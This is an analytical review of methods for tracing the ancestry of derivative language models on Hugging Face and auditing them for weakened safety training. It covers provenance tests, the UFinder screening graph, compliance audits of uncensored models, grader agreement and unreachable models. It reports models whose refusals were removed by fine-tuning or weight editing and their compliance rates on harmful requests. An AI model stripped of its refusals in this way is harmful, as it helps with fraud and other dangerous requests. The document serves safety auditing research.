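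Zhu and colleagues tested the 210 pairs formed by 21 public models with the architecture of Meta's 7-billion-weight Llama. All 69 related pairs had negligible p-values, some below 10⁻³⁰⁷, while the p-values for unrelated pairs were not unusually small. Llama 2 and its predecessor, for example, share a developer and an architecture but not their starting weights, and the two faster tests gave p-values of 0.60 and 0.25 for that pair.

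The tests also gave few false positives on models that were similar but unrelated. The researchers trained two models with the same recipe and data but different random starts, and compared them with four tests at each of four stages. One of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about as many as expected by chance.

Comparing the models' answers would have given some wrong results. CodeLlama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, differs more from Llama 2 in its next-word predictions than two unrelated models do, but the weight tests identified it as a relative. They also linked Miqu, a leaked 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. Two other models of the same size and architecture had p-values above 0.5.

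Another version of the test works on models with different architectures. Its results have not been proven to be valid p-values, but they behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs of models. This version can also compare individual layers, and Zhu and colleagues used it to find which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

None of these tests shows whether one model was derived from the other or both came from the same parent. If two developers separately fine-tune Llama 2, comparing their models will give a very small p-value, and so will comparing either model with Llama 2. The tests are therefore much better suited to sorting a sample into families than to finding the right parent for a comparison of refusals.

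### Comparing answers instead of weights

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes an ancestry test that needs only a model's outputs, so it can be used when the weights are private. The test sends the same short random prompts to a suspect model and a possible parent, records the next token each predicts, and calculates how often the two agree. It avoids prompts with obvious continuations, such as "To be or not to", because nearly every model would agree on those.

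Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the test needs controls, which are similar models that are clearly not the suspect's ancestors. The suspect must agree with the possible parent significantly more often than with any control.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with a possible parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 35%. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 10% of the time with 300 prompts, but about 0.003% of the time with 3,000, so with the larger sample the auditor could be confident that the extra agreement is real.

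Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on popular Hugging Face models, with 100 derivatives in a benchmark of larger models and 383 in one of smaller models. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true parent-child relationships that the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, 1 to 4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion weights | Recall |
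|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Nikolić and colleagues report precision of 90% to 95% and recall of 80% to 90% with 3,000 prompts. Using more prompts finds more of the true relationships but lowers precision, because the test begins to detect slight similarities between models that have no common ancestor. For example, two models trained separately on medical texts may often predict the same next word.

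Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% on the larger models and below 10% on the smaller ones, which were a more varied group. An auditor testing a programming model therefore needs other programming models as controls. The researchers also found that 500 prompts, selected because the known models disagreed most on them, gave similar accuracy to 3,000 random ones.

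The controls were all pre-trained base models, so the benchmarks show mainly that the test can identify the right base. They are much weaker evidence that it could pick out the direct parent among several fine-tunes of that base, which an auditor would often need to do.

#### Returning several possible ancestors

A test that names a single parent can't identify every ancestor of a model that has several. In *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present a method that instead returns a set of candidates, which should include every true ancestor with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

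The method measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's, then tests whether the nearest candidate is closer than chance would explain. It estimates what chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the distances among the candidates for each prompt. If the nearest candidate passes the test, the method adds it to the set and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate passes.

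Qiu and colleagues collected 455 language models with up to three billion weights. When a suspect model had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set of candidates identified as ancestors contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. An auditor could then examine two or three models closely instead of 50.

The probability guarantee is weaker than it sounds. A candidate enters the set only if its answers are unusually close to the suspect's, so the method would miss an ancestor if later training had removed the resemblance. The researchers filled the candidate lists with randomly chosen unrelated models, whereas a real list might include the suspect's siblings, which could enter the set without being ancestors.

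#### Shared mistakes

Unusual mistakes shared by two models are stronger evidence of common ancestry than shared correct answers. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) apply this idea to multiple-choice questions. They group questions into "decision regions" by the option a model chooses, then measure how often a suspect model makes the same choices as the source model.

The Stemma method selects questions that the source model gets wrong. The source must confidently choose the same wrong option even when the options are reordered, and unrelated models must rarely choose it. In one example with 40 random questions, a Qwen model agreed with its own fine-tune on 32 and with a separate Qwen model on 21. With 40 selected questions, it agreed with the fine-tune on 39 and with the separate model on 10.

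Across 770 pairs from 56 public models, Stemma detected 87.8% of related pairs with a false-positive rate of 1%. Its detection rate was 93.5% in a further test on 1,260 pairs, where the suspected derivatives ran with different prompts and settings. The auditor needs the source model's token probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only text answers from the suspected derivative.

### Checking one model against a thousand candidates

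An auditor who finds a model with no declared parent may have to compare it with every plausible base, so even a false-positive rate of 1% can produce many false matches. If there are 1,000 candidates and only one is the true base, the other 999 will produce about 10 false matches on average. A test that detects 87.8% of true relationships would then give about 11 matches in total, about 8% of them correct. Across 300 such models, the auditor would get about 3,000 false matches.

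The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false match below 5% across 1,000 candidates, each one must have a p-value below

0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005.

The correction still works when the candidates are related and their results are therefore correlated. For 300 models with 1,000 candidates each, the threshold would be about 0.00000017.

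Some tests can meet a threshold of 0.00005 more easily than others. The faster independence tests gave related models p-values so small that the correction makes no practical difference. The shuffling version would need at least 19,999 shuffles to reach 0.00005. Stemma's cut-off is hard to set because a false-positive rate of 0.00005 is one in 20,000, and the main benchmark had only 770 pairs. An auditor would need many more unrelated pairs to find which score is that rare among them.

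Nikolić and colleagues reduce false matches in another way. Their test identifies at most one parent. It finds the candidate most similar to the suspect, then uses a refinement of the Bonferroni correction to check whether that candidate is significantly more similar than every other candidate and control.

A correction of this kind cannot remove similarity caused by something other than descent. If two separately trained medical models really agree more often than the controls, using more prompts will make the p-value smaller and the false match more convincing. Better controls and checking the weights would help.

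An auditor can also shorten the list of candidates before testing. If only 40 of the 1,000 candidates have the same layer sizes as the suspect in their configuration files, the threshold rises to 0.05/40 = 0.00125. The auditor has to do this before seeing any test results, because dropping candidates afterwards would make the threshold too lenient. Matching on layer sizes would exclude the true base if the suspect's maker had removed layers.

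Shortening the list also saves storage. A model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so 1,000 such models would need about 14 terabytes. The auditor could run an independence test on the 40 remaining candidates to find the family, then use distances and upload dates within that family to look for the parent.

### Merges, distillation and long further training

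Merges are difficult for any method that assumes one parent per model. In a small experiment with MoTHer, Horwitz and colleagues averaged the weights of three image models in pairs, fine-tuned the merged models and identified both parents every time. But they had only three candidate parents, and one parent could leave a much weaker trace than the other. One merge had a similarity of 0.98 to one parent and 0.19 to the other, where 1 means identical direction. With thousands of candidates, an auditor could easily overlook the second parent.

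The atlas method avoids the problem by reading a merge's parents from its model card, where popular merging software lists them. If the card doesn't name the parents, the method treats the merge as if it had only one parent. Provenance sets allow for several ancestors, but the test cases came from chains in which one model descends from another. The 96% figure is therefore for finding a parent and a grandparent rather than the two parents of a merge.

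Independence tests can help when a model combines whole layers from different sources. StripedHyena, a language model with an unusual architecture, has some layers from a Mistral model and others from elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models part by part and found that they probably share the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and some attention weights.

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. If the new model starts from its own random weights, an independence test will correctly classify the two as unrelated, however closely the new model imitates the old one. The new model also falls outside the definition of a derivative used for audits, because nobody made it from the old model's weights. But it may have learned the old model's behaviour, including when to refuse, so an auditor who relies on weights could miss a reason why the two behave alike.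 An output test might detect the resemblance, but that would not prove that weights were copied.

The word "distilled" in a model's name doesn't show which of these happened. Zhu and colleagues' test found DistilGPT2 closely related to GPT-2, presumably because the smaller model began with some of the larger one's weights.

Long further training seems to weaken independence tests less than output tests. Llemma, a mathematical model descended from Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the amount used for Llama 2 itself, but the independence test still gave a negligible p-value. A model's answers can change much more, as the comparison of CodeLlama with Llama 2 showed, and Nikolić and colleagues expect their output test to miss some heavily retrained models. The true parent was not the model with the most similar answers in 7% of cases among the larger models and 11%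 among the smaller ones.

Disguising a model can also defeat some of these tests. Failing to find a relative is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, particularly if the uploader had a reason to hide the model's origin.

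## Automated audits: how they work and what they found

An auditor with a list of derivatives can look for the unsafe ones by screening or running them. Screening means predicting a model's behaviour from its records, such as its name, card, tags and links to other models. Software can screen many thousands of models this way without loading any of them. Running means loading a model, sending it harmful requests and grading the replies. This shows what the model does, but it takes so much longer that three recent audits ran only 24, 25 and 106 models.

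### Running a model, step by step

1. The auditor downloads the model's files. For an adapter, this includes the base model it works with.
2. The auditor loads the files with software that can read their format. Copies packaged for home computers usually need a different program from full-size models.
3. The auditor puts each request into the model's chat template, a pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Model families have different templates. The auditor may also add a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that comes before the conversation.
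4. The model generates a reply. The auditor sets a maximum length and a temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At temperature 0 the model always picks the likeliest next word, so it should give the same reply every time.
5. A grader decides whether the reply complies with the request. A person can grade a few hundred replies. For larger numbers, auditors use a list of typical refusal phrases or another language model.
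6. The auditor repeats the test on the base model and compares the two rates.

The test requests also have to suit the model. A general list may miss the faults of a derivative made for doctors, for example. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a dozen public sets of test requests, including one of harmful medical requests.

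### The cost of running everything

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, rejected running every model on Hugging Face because it would take too long. They put the number of language models there at 700,000 in June 2024 and the time to install each one at 10 minutes or more. Installation alone would take one machine at least 7 million minutes, or about 13 years.

The 700,000 figure probably counts models of every kind. Lin and colleagues took it from a news article, and according to AI World's dates, the whole hub didn't reach a million models until around the end of 2024. About 30% of the models in the January 2025 snapshot that Ajibode and colleagues used were identifiable language models. At that share, the hub would have held about 210,000 language models in June 2024, and installing them would take four years. The true number of language models is probably between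 210,000 and 700,000, because many have no task label to identify them.

An auditor could also rent a hundred machines and install 700,000 models in seven weeks, though the hub has since grown to more than 3 million. An auditor who only wants to estimate the share of unsafe models can install a random sample of 300 in about 50 hours. But Lin and colleagues wanted a complete list of unsafe models, and compiling one from tests would take too much machine time.

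### Screening by association

They therefore built a screening program called UFinder, based on the principle that a model is likely to be uncensored if its parent is, or if its maker trained it on harmful material. In one example, a model's card did not mention safety, but its metadata showed that the maker had fine-tuned an uncensored model on a dataset of harmful content. When the researchers ran this model, it answered 51 of 55 harmful requests.

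UFinder represents 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets as points in a graph, with an arrow from each model or dataset to anything that somebody made from it. It first converts each point's description and declared ancestry into a list of 4,096 numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar numbers. It then combines the lists of neighbouring points. For a model *v*, the new list is

*h*′ᵥ = Σ *α*ᵥᵤ *W* *h*ᵤ,

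where the sum runs over the neighbours *u*, *h*ᵤ is a neighbour's list, and *W* is a grid of numbers that the program learns in training. The weight *α*ᵥᵤ determines how much each neighbour counts. The program learns how to set these weights too, and they add up to 1 for each model. A final step turns the combined list into a probability that the model is uncensored.

As a simplified example, suppose each list is a single number for how suspicious a point looks, and there is no *W*. A model with an almost empty card has two neighbours, an uncensored parent with a value of 0.9 and an ordinary dataset with a value of 0.2. If the parent has a weight of 0.7 and the dataset 0.3, the model gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, and UFinder would probably flag it.

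Lin and colleagues needed labelled examples to train the program. They collected 1,218 uncensored models that were either listed in a third-party directory or tagged "uncensored". For the other class, they collected 1,218 models from companies and non-profit organisations, choosing models whose descriptions mention safety training. They then tested how well several methods reproduced these labels on models held back from training.

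| Method | Accuracy on labelled models |
|---|---|
| UFinder | 98.9% |
| UFinder without the datasets | 98.3% |
| Spreading labels along the links, ignoring the text | 87.0% |
| Asking a language model to judge the records | 85.4% |
| Searching for suspicious words | 74.2% |

The datasets add only half a percentage point. It is harder to tell how much the links between models add, because the comparison doesn't include a program trained on the same text without links.

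The 98.9% also comes from an easier task than the one UFinder has on the hub. Nobody ran the labelled models, so the score measures agreement with their descriptions. The censored models come from established organisations and the uncensored ones mostly from individuals, so a program could score well by learning to recognise a company's model card. The labelled set also contains few harmless fine-tunes by hobbyists, the most common kind of derivative, so it gives little idea of how often UFinder would flag one by mistake.

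### What the 11,598 flagged models are

UFinder flagged 11,598 of the 17,104 models, or 68%. Lin and colleagues describe these as uncensored models discovered among more than 700,000, but most of the 700,000 were never in the graph. The researchers found 15,732 of the 17,104 by searching the hub for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). The other 1,372 came from sources such as searches for well-known model names. The 68% is therefore the share flagged in a set the researchers had chosen because it looked suspicious.

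About three-quarters of the flagged models (8,647) are compressed copies, nearly all of them quantized. Folding these into their sources would leave roughly 2,950.

The list also uses a broad definition of "uncensored". Lin and colleagues include any model that lacks proper content filtering and ethical safeguards, whether somebody removed them or they were never there. The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model with no safety training. Together with six other original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, it accounts for about 40% of all downloads on the list. Someone who cites the list's downloads as evidence of demand for models with weakened refusals would be counting many people who wanted an ordinary base model.

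The definition is also hard to apply consistently. UFinder flagged Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and Lin and colleagues recorded this as an error because they believed the model had been through safety training. But Meta also publishes Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and Han and Takahashi, in *Safety Direction Adapter*, treat the version without "Instruct" in its name as the raw one. If they are right, UFinder's answer fits the definition and Lin and colleagues' label was wrong.

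### How far the check supports the list

Lin and colleagues ran 84 of the flagged models and report that all were uncensored. If these were a random sample of the list, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/84, or 3.6%, on the share of wrong entries. The precision (the share of correct entries) would then be above about 96%.

Only 48 of the 84 models were drawn at random, however. The researchers sorted the flagged models by how their makers had produced them (training, direct weight editing, merging or compression) and drew 12 at random from each group. The other 36 are the base models of those 48, which the researchers added afterwards. Compressed copies make up most of the list, and all 12 results for them were correct, but 12 results establish only that the precision for this group is at least about 78%. For the whole list, the 48 random draws support a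 lower limit of about 83%. The real precision may well be higher, but the check is too small to show it.

The paper also gives no cut-off for counting a model as confirmed. On average, the 84 models answered 69% of the 55 harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models classed as censored. Without a cut-off, a reader can't tell how far the least compliant of the 84 was from an ordinary model.

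None of this shows how many uncensored models UFinder missed. The 22 censored models were base models of the 48, so they don't represent the 5,506 that UFinder left unflagged, let alone models outside the graph. Uncensored models outside the graph could easily outnumber the ones on UFinder's list. Ajibode and colleagues identified about 317,000 language models on the hub in January 2025. If 4% of the roughly 300,000 outside the graph were uncensored, that would be 12,000 models, more than UFinder flagged. An auditor could estimate how many were missed by running a random sample of unflagged models.

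### How flagged models compare with their bases

Because they had run the base models too, Lin and colleagues could compare each group of 12 with its bases.

| How the maker produced the model | Requests answered by the flagged models | Requests answered by their bases |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 78% | 21% |
| Weight editing | 68% | 13% |
| Merging | 66% | 62% |
| Compression | 68% | 72% |

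Fine-tuned and edited models answered far more requests than their bases, while merged and compressed models mostly kept the behaviour they started with. The four-point drop for compressed models could easily be chance, given so few models and requests. The compression result supports grouping quantized copies with their sources when counting how many people have weakened a model. It may not hold for very coarse quantization, since Fraser and colleagues cite experiments in which 2-bit copies were more vulnerable than 4-bit or 8-bit ones.

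### Models that advertise the change

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj searched for models using 18 keywords and then ran some of the models found. Some keywords, such as "uncensored", are fairly clear signs of weakened safety training, but others are much weaker signs. "Roleplay" finds models for interactive fiction, many of which may refuse dangerous requests as often as their base models do, and "unlock" could match an advertising phrase on any model's card. The 8,608 repositories that remained after filtering therefore include an unknown number of ordinary models.

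Sokhansanj chose 20 of these for testing, along with five unmodified models as controls. On average, the 20 complied with 80.0% of 50 harmful requests and the controls with 19.2%. For requests such as writing a script for a fraud, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. It rose least for requests that invite prejudice, perhaps because people who weaken safety training care less about such requests.

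The figures are good evidence that models of this kind comply much more often than ordinary ones. They are weaker evidence about the 8,608 repositories, because of how Sokhansanj chose the 20. His script ranked the models in each family by size, gave extra weight to releases from the previous six months, and kept the top one. Because this rule favours large, recent models, it selected unusual ones. None of the 20 has fewer than 14 billion weights, whereas the most common size in the collection is about 8 billion. His finding that size makes no difference to compliance therefore applies only to models with 14 to 70 billion weights. Sokhansanj nonetheless calls the sample representative and expects the findings to hold for a larger set.

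The rule doesn't quite match the list of tested models either. Ten of the 20 have "Qwen" in their names, so the script must have treated different versions or sizes of Qwen as separate families. Eighteen of the 20 have names indicating that their refusals were removed. Models that the search found only through a word like "roleplay" are barely represented, if at all. It would make no sense to multiply 8,608 by 80% to get the number of compliant models or harmful answers.

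The difference of 60.8 points is also a comparison between two groups, and judging by their names, only about four of the 20 models descend from one of the five controls. The controls' average depends heavily on one model, DeepSeek's distilled version of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, which complied with about 39% of requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. With different controls, the difference could have been several points larger or smaller, but it would almost certainly still have been large.

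Scoring rules matter less here. Sokhansanj counted full or partial compliance as compliant and everything else as a refusal, including crashes (0.6% of the modified models' replies) and nonsense (2.6%). Leaving these replies out would raise the modified models' compliance rate from 80.0% to 82.6%. The controls produced no crashes or nonsense.

The requests affect both rates. Sokhansanj had a language model draft them and then edited them by hand. He avoided the best-known public sets in case the makers of uncensored models had used those for training. Some requests test European or Chinese regulations, and one is for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many readers outside China would not consider such a poem harmful. The unmodified models also complied more often with requests in the broad category that includes this one, so 19.2% overstates how often they gave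 help that most people would consider dangerous.

### Ordinary fine-tunes

Most people who fine-tune a model are not trying to weaken its refusals, so an audit of uncensored models can't show how ordinary derivatives behave. Han and Takahashi came closer to showing this by testing published fine-tunes made for a wide range of purposes, including programming, calling software tools and cybersecurity.

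Han and Takahashi's selection favoured well-documented models. After the keyword filter cut their 2,688 candidates to roughly 1,300, a language model scored each remaining model's card on whether it described the task, the training method, the data and any safety measures. They read the highest-scoring cards and picked a varied set by hand, including some models that had deliberately been made less safe by their makers. In the main study they tested 14 small models, comparing 12 of them with the other two, which are official reference models. They also tested ten larger models, including two reference models. They say their averages apply to the models in the study and not to the hub as a whole.

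Each model received requests from 15 public test sets that measure four things: harmful compliance in general, help with cyberattacks, refusal of harmless requests, and general ability. For the first two, the score is

*S* = 100 × (1 − *H*),

where *H* is the harmful compliance rate, averaged over five test sets. A loss of five points in *S* is therefore a rise of five percentage points in harmful compliance. The table shows the average loss compared with the reference model, so a negative number is an improvement.

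| Reference model | Models compared | Safety | Cyber safety | Accepting harmless requests | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion weights | 8 | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen, 1.7 billion | 4 | −0.7 | 2.3 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 4 | −1.4 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen, 27 billion | 4 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

General ability fell in all four groups, and by more than safety did. Safety fell in two groups and rose slightly in the other two. The small Qwen derivatives mainly became worse at accepting harmless requests, and all four derivatives refused more of these than the reference model did.

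The largest average safety loss, 4.9 points for the eight small Llama models, is partly due to the inclusion of Llama-3.2-1B, the raw version that came before the reference model. It scores 17.5 points below the reference, but that gap isn't a loss, because Meta had not yet added the safety training. Without Llama-3.2-1B, the average loss is 3.1 points.

Another of the eight lost 14.2 points, and its scores on all four measures are close to the raw version's. Its maker may have started from the raw version too, in which case the reference model is the wrong comparison. Excluding it as well would lower the average loss to about 1.3 points. In this example of the wrong-parent problem, two of the eight models account for most of the reported loss.

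Individual models differ much more than the averages do. Among the seven Llama models left after excluding the raw version, the change ranges from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. Even if these models were a random sample, the average loss of 3.1 points would be uncertain by nearly 6 points in either direction, so it is compatible with no loss. Among the four small Qwen models, one lost 13.5 points and another gained 18.5.

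One model in the Llama group lost only 1.9 points for safety, even though its maker had edited its weights to remove refusals. That small drop looks odd beside the other audits. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, edited models answered 68% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for their bases. The drop may be small partly because the reference model scored only 55.8 out of 100 for safety, which left less room to fall. Han and Takahashi also gave every model the same system prompt, which told it to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison fair, but the results may not show how each model behaves with its own default settings. The grading could also have hidden part of the difference.

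### How far graders agree

The audits graded replies in very different ways. Lin and colleagues searched each reply for 227 refusal phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", and counted it as an answer if it contained none of them. This method is fast and always gives the same result, but it counts pure nonsense as an answer, whereas Sokhansanj would have counted it as a refusal. It may also count a useful answer as a refusal if the answer starts with a standard warning. Lin and colleagues therefore also had two language models rate each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. Both models' ratings averaged 4.2 for the uncensored models, and their averages for the censored models were 1.9 and 1.8.

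Sokhansanj tested five language models as graders before choosing one. He sorted 300 replies into six categories himself and measured how often each grader agreed with him.

| Grader | Same category out of six | Same verdict on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.7% | 89.0% |
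| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |

He used GPT-5 for the published results. Its agreement with one person's labels is very high for a task with six categories. Without a second person's labels for the same replies, nobody can tell how much of that agreement comes from clear categories and how much from one reader's habits. Llama 3.3 70B, which came last, is one of the two models that Lin and colleagues used to rate harmfulness. Their average ratings could still be sound, because errors on single replies can cancel out, but their ratings of individual replies are less reliable.

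A poor grader does more than add noise. If it gives the right verdict on a fraction *a* of replies and is equally likely to err on compliant and non-compliant ones, then

measured difference = true difference × (2*a* − 1).

Suppose a derivative complies with 80% of requests and its base with 20%. An audit using a grader that is right 68.3% of the time would report 61% and 39%, shrinking the difference from 60 points to 22. At 99.7% accuracy, the difference would hardly change. This calculation is only a guide because it assumes that graders err equally in both directions, and real graders may not. Still, it shows how an audit with weak graders could miss a large change.

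Han and Takahashi used three fairly small language models as graders and took the majority verdict. Across 275,966 graded replies, all three agreed only 22.4% of the time. Pairs of graders agreed 53.5%, 49.0% and 36.2% of the time. These figures imply that all three gave different labels to about 6% of the replies, and a fixed order of priority decided the label for those. Three graders choosing at random between two labels would all agree 25% of the time, though this is a rough comparison because some of the tests had more than two possible labels. Agreement was higher on the multiple-choice tests than on the open-ended ones, so for harmful requests it must have been lower than the overall figure.

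Han and Takahashi consider split votes normal for ambiguous replies and argue that a majority is more reliable than a single grader. They also found that using only one of the three graders could turn a measured gain in safety into a loss on the same replies, which is a good reason not to rely on just one. A majority vote can't correct mistakes that the graders share, though. In one example, a reply that began by apologising and declining to help was labelled a successful attack, although the rest may have gone on to comply. Han and Takahashi had no human-labelled sample for measuring how often the majority was wrong, and they take the measured differences to indicate direction only. A loss of 3.1 points is therefore hard to interpret.

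Even a correct verdict of compliance doesn't show how harmful a reply is. Fraser and colleagues found that one model's reply to a request for hate speech technically complied but was essentially harmless, while another model's reply to the same request was highly toxic. Both counted equally towards the compliance rate.

### How much scores move by chance

Fraser and colleagues measured how much a safety score changes when nothing important about the model or the test has changed. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two harmless question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They ran each fine-tuning five times with different random seeds (which determine, for example, the order of the training examples) and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. With a further experiment, this gave them 150 models, which they tested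 with 440 harmful requests.

In the most extreme case, Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes with the same recipe but different seeds complied with between 73% and 82% of the requests. Some of this nine-point spread may come from variation in the models' answers, which change from run to run at the temperature of 0.7 used for this comparison. When the researchers tested the same model five times at that temperature, its score changed each time. Scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones.

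Temperature alone also affected the Llama models, which complied more often on average at 0.7 than at 0. The Mistral models showed no clear difference. Published test sets have used temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0, so two audits can report different compliance rates for the same file even if neither made a mistake.

Fine-tuning made the models comply with harmful requests substantially more often in every case, even though the training data were harmless. Fraser and colleagues interpret this as a loss of safety, and they describe both starting models as instruction-tuned. But they link to versions without "Instruct" in their names, and both developers publish separate Instruct versions. A model without instruction tuning may fail to answer a harmful request because it continues the text instead of replying to it. Training it on questions and answers would teach it to reply, so its compliance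 rate would rise even if it had rarely refused before.

The further experiment fits this explanation. Fraser and colleagues had the original Llama model write its own answers to the same questions, then fine-tuned it on those answers. Harmful compliance rose far less than with the human-written answers, and it fell after one pass through the Dolly questions. They conclude that new content in the training data causes most of the damage, rather than the mechanics of fine-tuning. Another possibility is that a raw model's own answers don't teach it much about answering questions. The measurements of random variation hold either way, because they compare models that share the same starting point.

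A derivative on a hub is a finished file, so the seed its maker used adds no error to a measurement of that file. Randomness in the replies does add error, which an auditor can reduce by sending each request several times and averaging the results, or mostly remove by setting the temperature to 0. However, the score then reflects behavior at a setting that many users don't choose.

The random seed matters when an auditor wants to attribute a model's behavior to its training recipe. Suppose that one model fine-tuned on legal documents complies with 82% of harmful requests and another fine-tuned on medical documents complies with 73%. This wouldn't show that legal training does more damage, because Fraser and colleagues found a gap of that size between models with identical training data. To separate the effect of the recipe from chance, an auditor needs several models made in the same way.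 Researchers can train these themselves, as Taraghi and colleagues did with three repeats of each setting, but an uploader usually publishes only one.

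## Models that audits cannot reach

Auditors cannot grade a derivative model if they fail to find, download or run it. Leaving out these unreachable models biases an estimate if they are unsafe more or less often than the rest. The rates may differ, because models become unreachable for many reasons, some of which are connected with safety.

| Kind | What the auditor finds | Likely effect of leaving such models out |
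|---|---|---|
| Gated | A public page, but the files require approval | Unclear, because cautious developers and makers of deliberately unsafe models both have reasons to use a gate |
| Private | A "not found" error | Unclear |
| Renamed | The same model under a new name | Small, apart from double counting |
| Deleted | A "not found" error | Unsafe share too low, if unsafe models disappear more often |
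| Disabled | A record of the model, but no usable files | Unsafe share too low, if the platform disables models for breaking its rules |
| Hosted only elsewhere | No entry on the hub | Unsafe share too low, if makers move to avoid removal |
| Shared only offline | No entry anywhere | Unsafe share too low, if makers want to avoid attention |
| Too large to run | Files that exceed the auditor's machines | Unclear, but the audit misses some of the most capable models |
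| Broken | Errors or gibberish | Unsafe share too high, if the model works for nobody |

Whether an unreachable model counts as missing depends on what the audit is meant to cover. An audit of public derivatives doesn't need a company's internal model that has never been public. If a model was public for a month before its owner hid it, it belongs in an audit covering that month.

### Gates, hidden pages and changed names

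According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, users must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the owner to get a gated model's files. Access is then immediate unless the owner has chosen to approve requests manually, in which case the owner can refuse. Owners can also ask for a company name, a country or a promise about how the person will use the model, and some grant access only after a payment outside the hub. Owners can block users in the European Union, identified by IP address, so the same script could give teams in Paris and New York access to different models.

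Gating is a greater obstacle to an automated audit than to an ordinary user. A program can download a gated model with a login token, but a person must first request access in a browser. The approval covers only that person, not their whole organisation. At one minute per request, getting access to 10,000 automatically approved models would take about 167 hours. The owner also sees who asked and can withdraw access without notice, even halfway through a test.

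Longpre and colleagues had annotators separate gates that require only a username and email address from those with further conditions. The distinction is also useful for audits, because any auditor willing to give those details can pass the first kind of gate, while further conditions might rule out the planned tests.

An auditor can at least count gated models, because their pages stay public. According to an answer in the forum thread *How to programmatically determine if a given model requires an API token*, software can read a model's gating status, but the field may come back empty unless the program requests it explicitly. In the popularity study by Wu and colleagues, the last filter was meant to remove broken, gated and private repositories, but it removed none from a set of 66,909 fairly popular models. It would be surprising if that set contained no gated models, since Hugging Face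 cites Meta's Llama 2 as an example of a gated release. Empty gating fields might explain the result.

Private models leave much less trace. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* says that an owner can switch a repository between public and private at any time. A private repository disappears from other people's search results, and they get the error "404 - Repo not found" if they visit its address. An outsider who sees this error can't tell whether the owner hid the model or deleted it. The owner can make a hidden model public again but can't restore a deleted one, according to Hugging Face's *Create and manage a repository*.

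When a model is renamed, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one. But SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* reports a flaw found by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. If an author deletes an account, somebody else can register the same username and upload a different model under the old name, which stops any redirect from that name. An auditor who repeats a test after six months could therefore download a stranger's weights and conclude that the model had changed. Auditors can prevent this by requesting a specific version of the repository instead of just its name.

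In Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api*, a model's record has separate fields for whether the model is gated and whether it is disabled. As long as the record is available, an auditor can count disabled models separately from other failed downloads.

The effect of these changes on download counts is less clear, because Hugging Face's explanation of its counting rules doesn't cover gating, renaming or deletion. Gating presumably lowers a model's count by turning away casual users and automated programs. Auditors have a deleted model's count only if they saved it before the page disappeared.

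### Large and broken models

Some public, ungated models are too large to test on the auditor's machines. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, which exceeds the 640 gigabytes of combined memory on eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors. The auditor can rent more machines or test a quantized copy, but results from a quantized copy describe only that copy.

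A model that fails to load may be broken for everyone, or it may need software the auditor hasn't installed. Even some of the models that Taraghi and colleagues trained themselves failed to run properly. A fair rule is to try the uploader's instructions before recording a model as broken. If the model still produces nothing usable, the auditor can reasonably count it as harmless in its current form, but should report it separately.

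### How many models disappear

The available figures suggest that few models disappear during a typical study. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) followed 52,227 repositories and found 95 (0.2%) inaccessible by the end. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) describes an attempt to copy the whole hub on 15 and 16 August 2022. That attempt produced 63,182 copies and 186 failures (0.3%), probably because owners were renaming repositories at the time.

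Losses can be much larger over longer periods or within particular groups. Horwitz and colleagues found nearly 5% of named source models missing, and the 10a Labs count lost 11% of its compressed copies when one account disappeared. A single decision by an owner or the platform can therefore remove more of a sampling frame than ordinary turnover does during a study.

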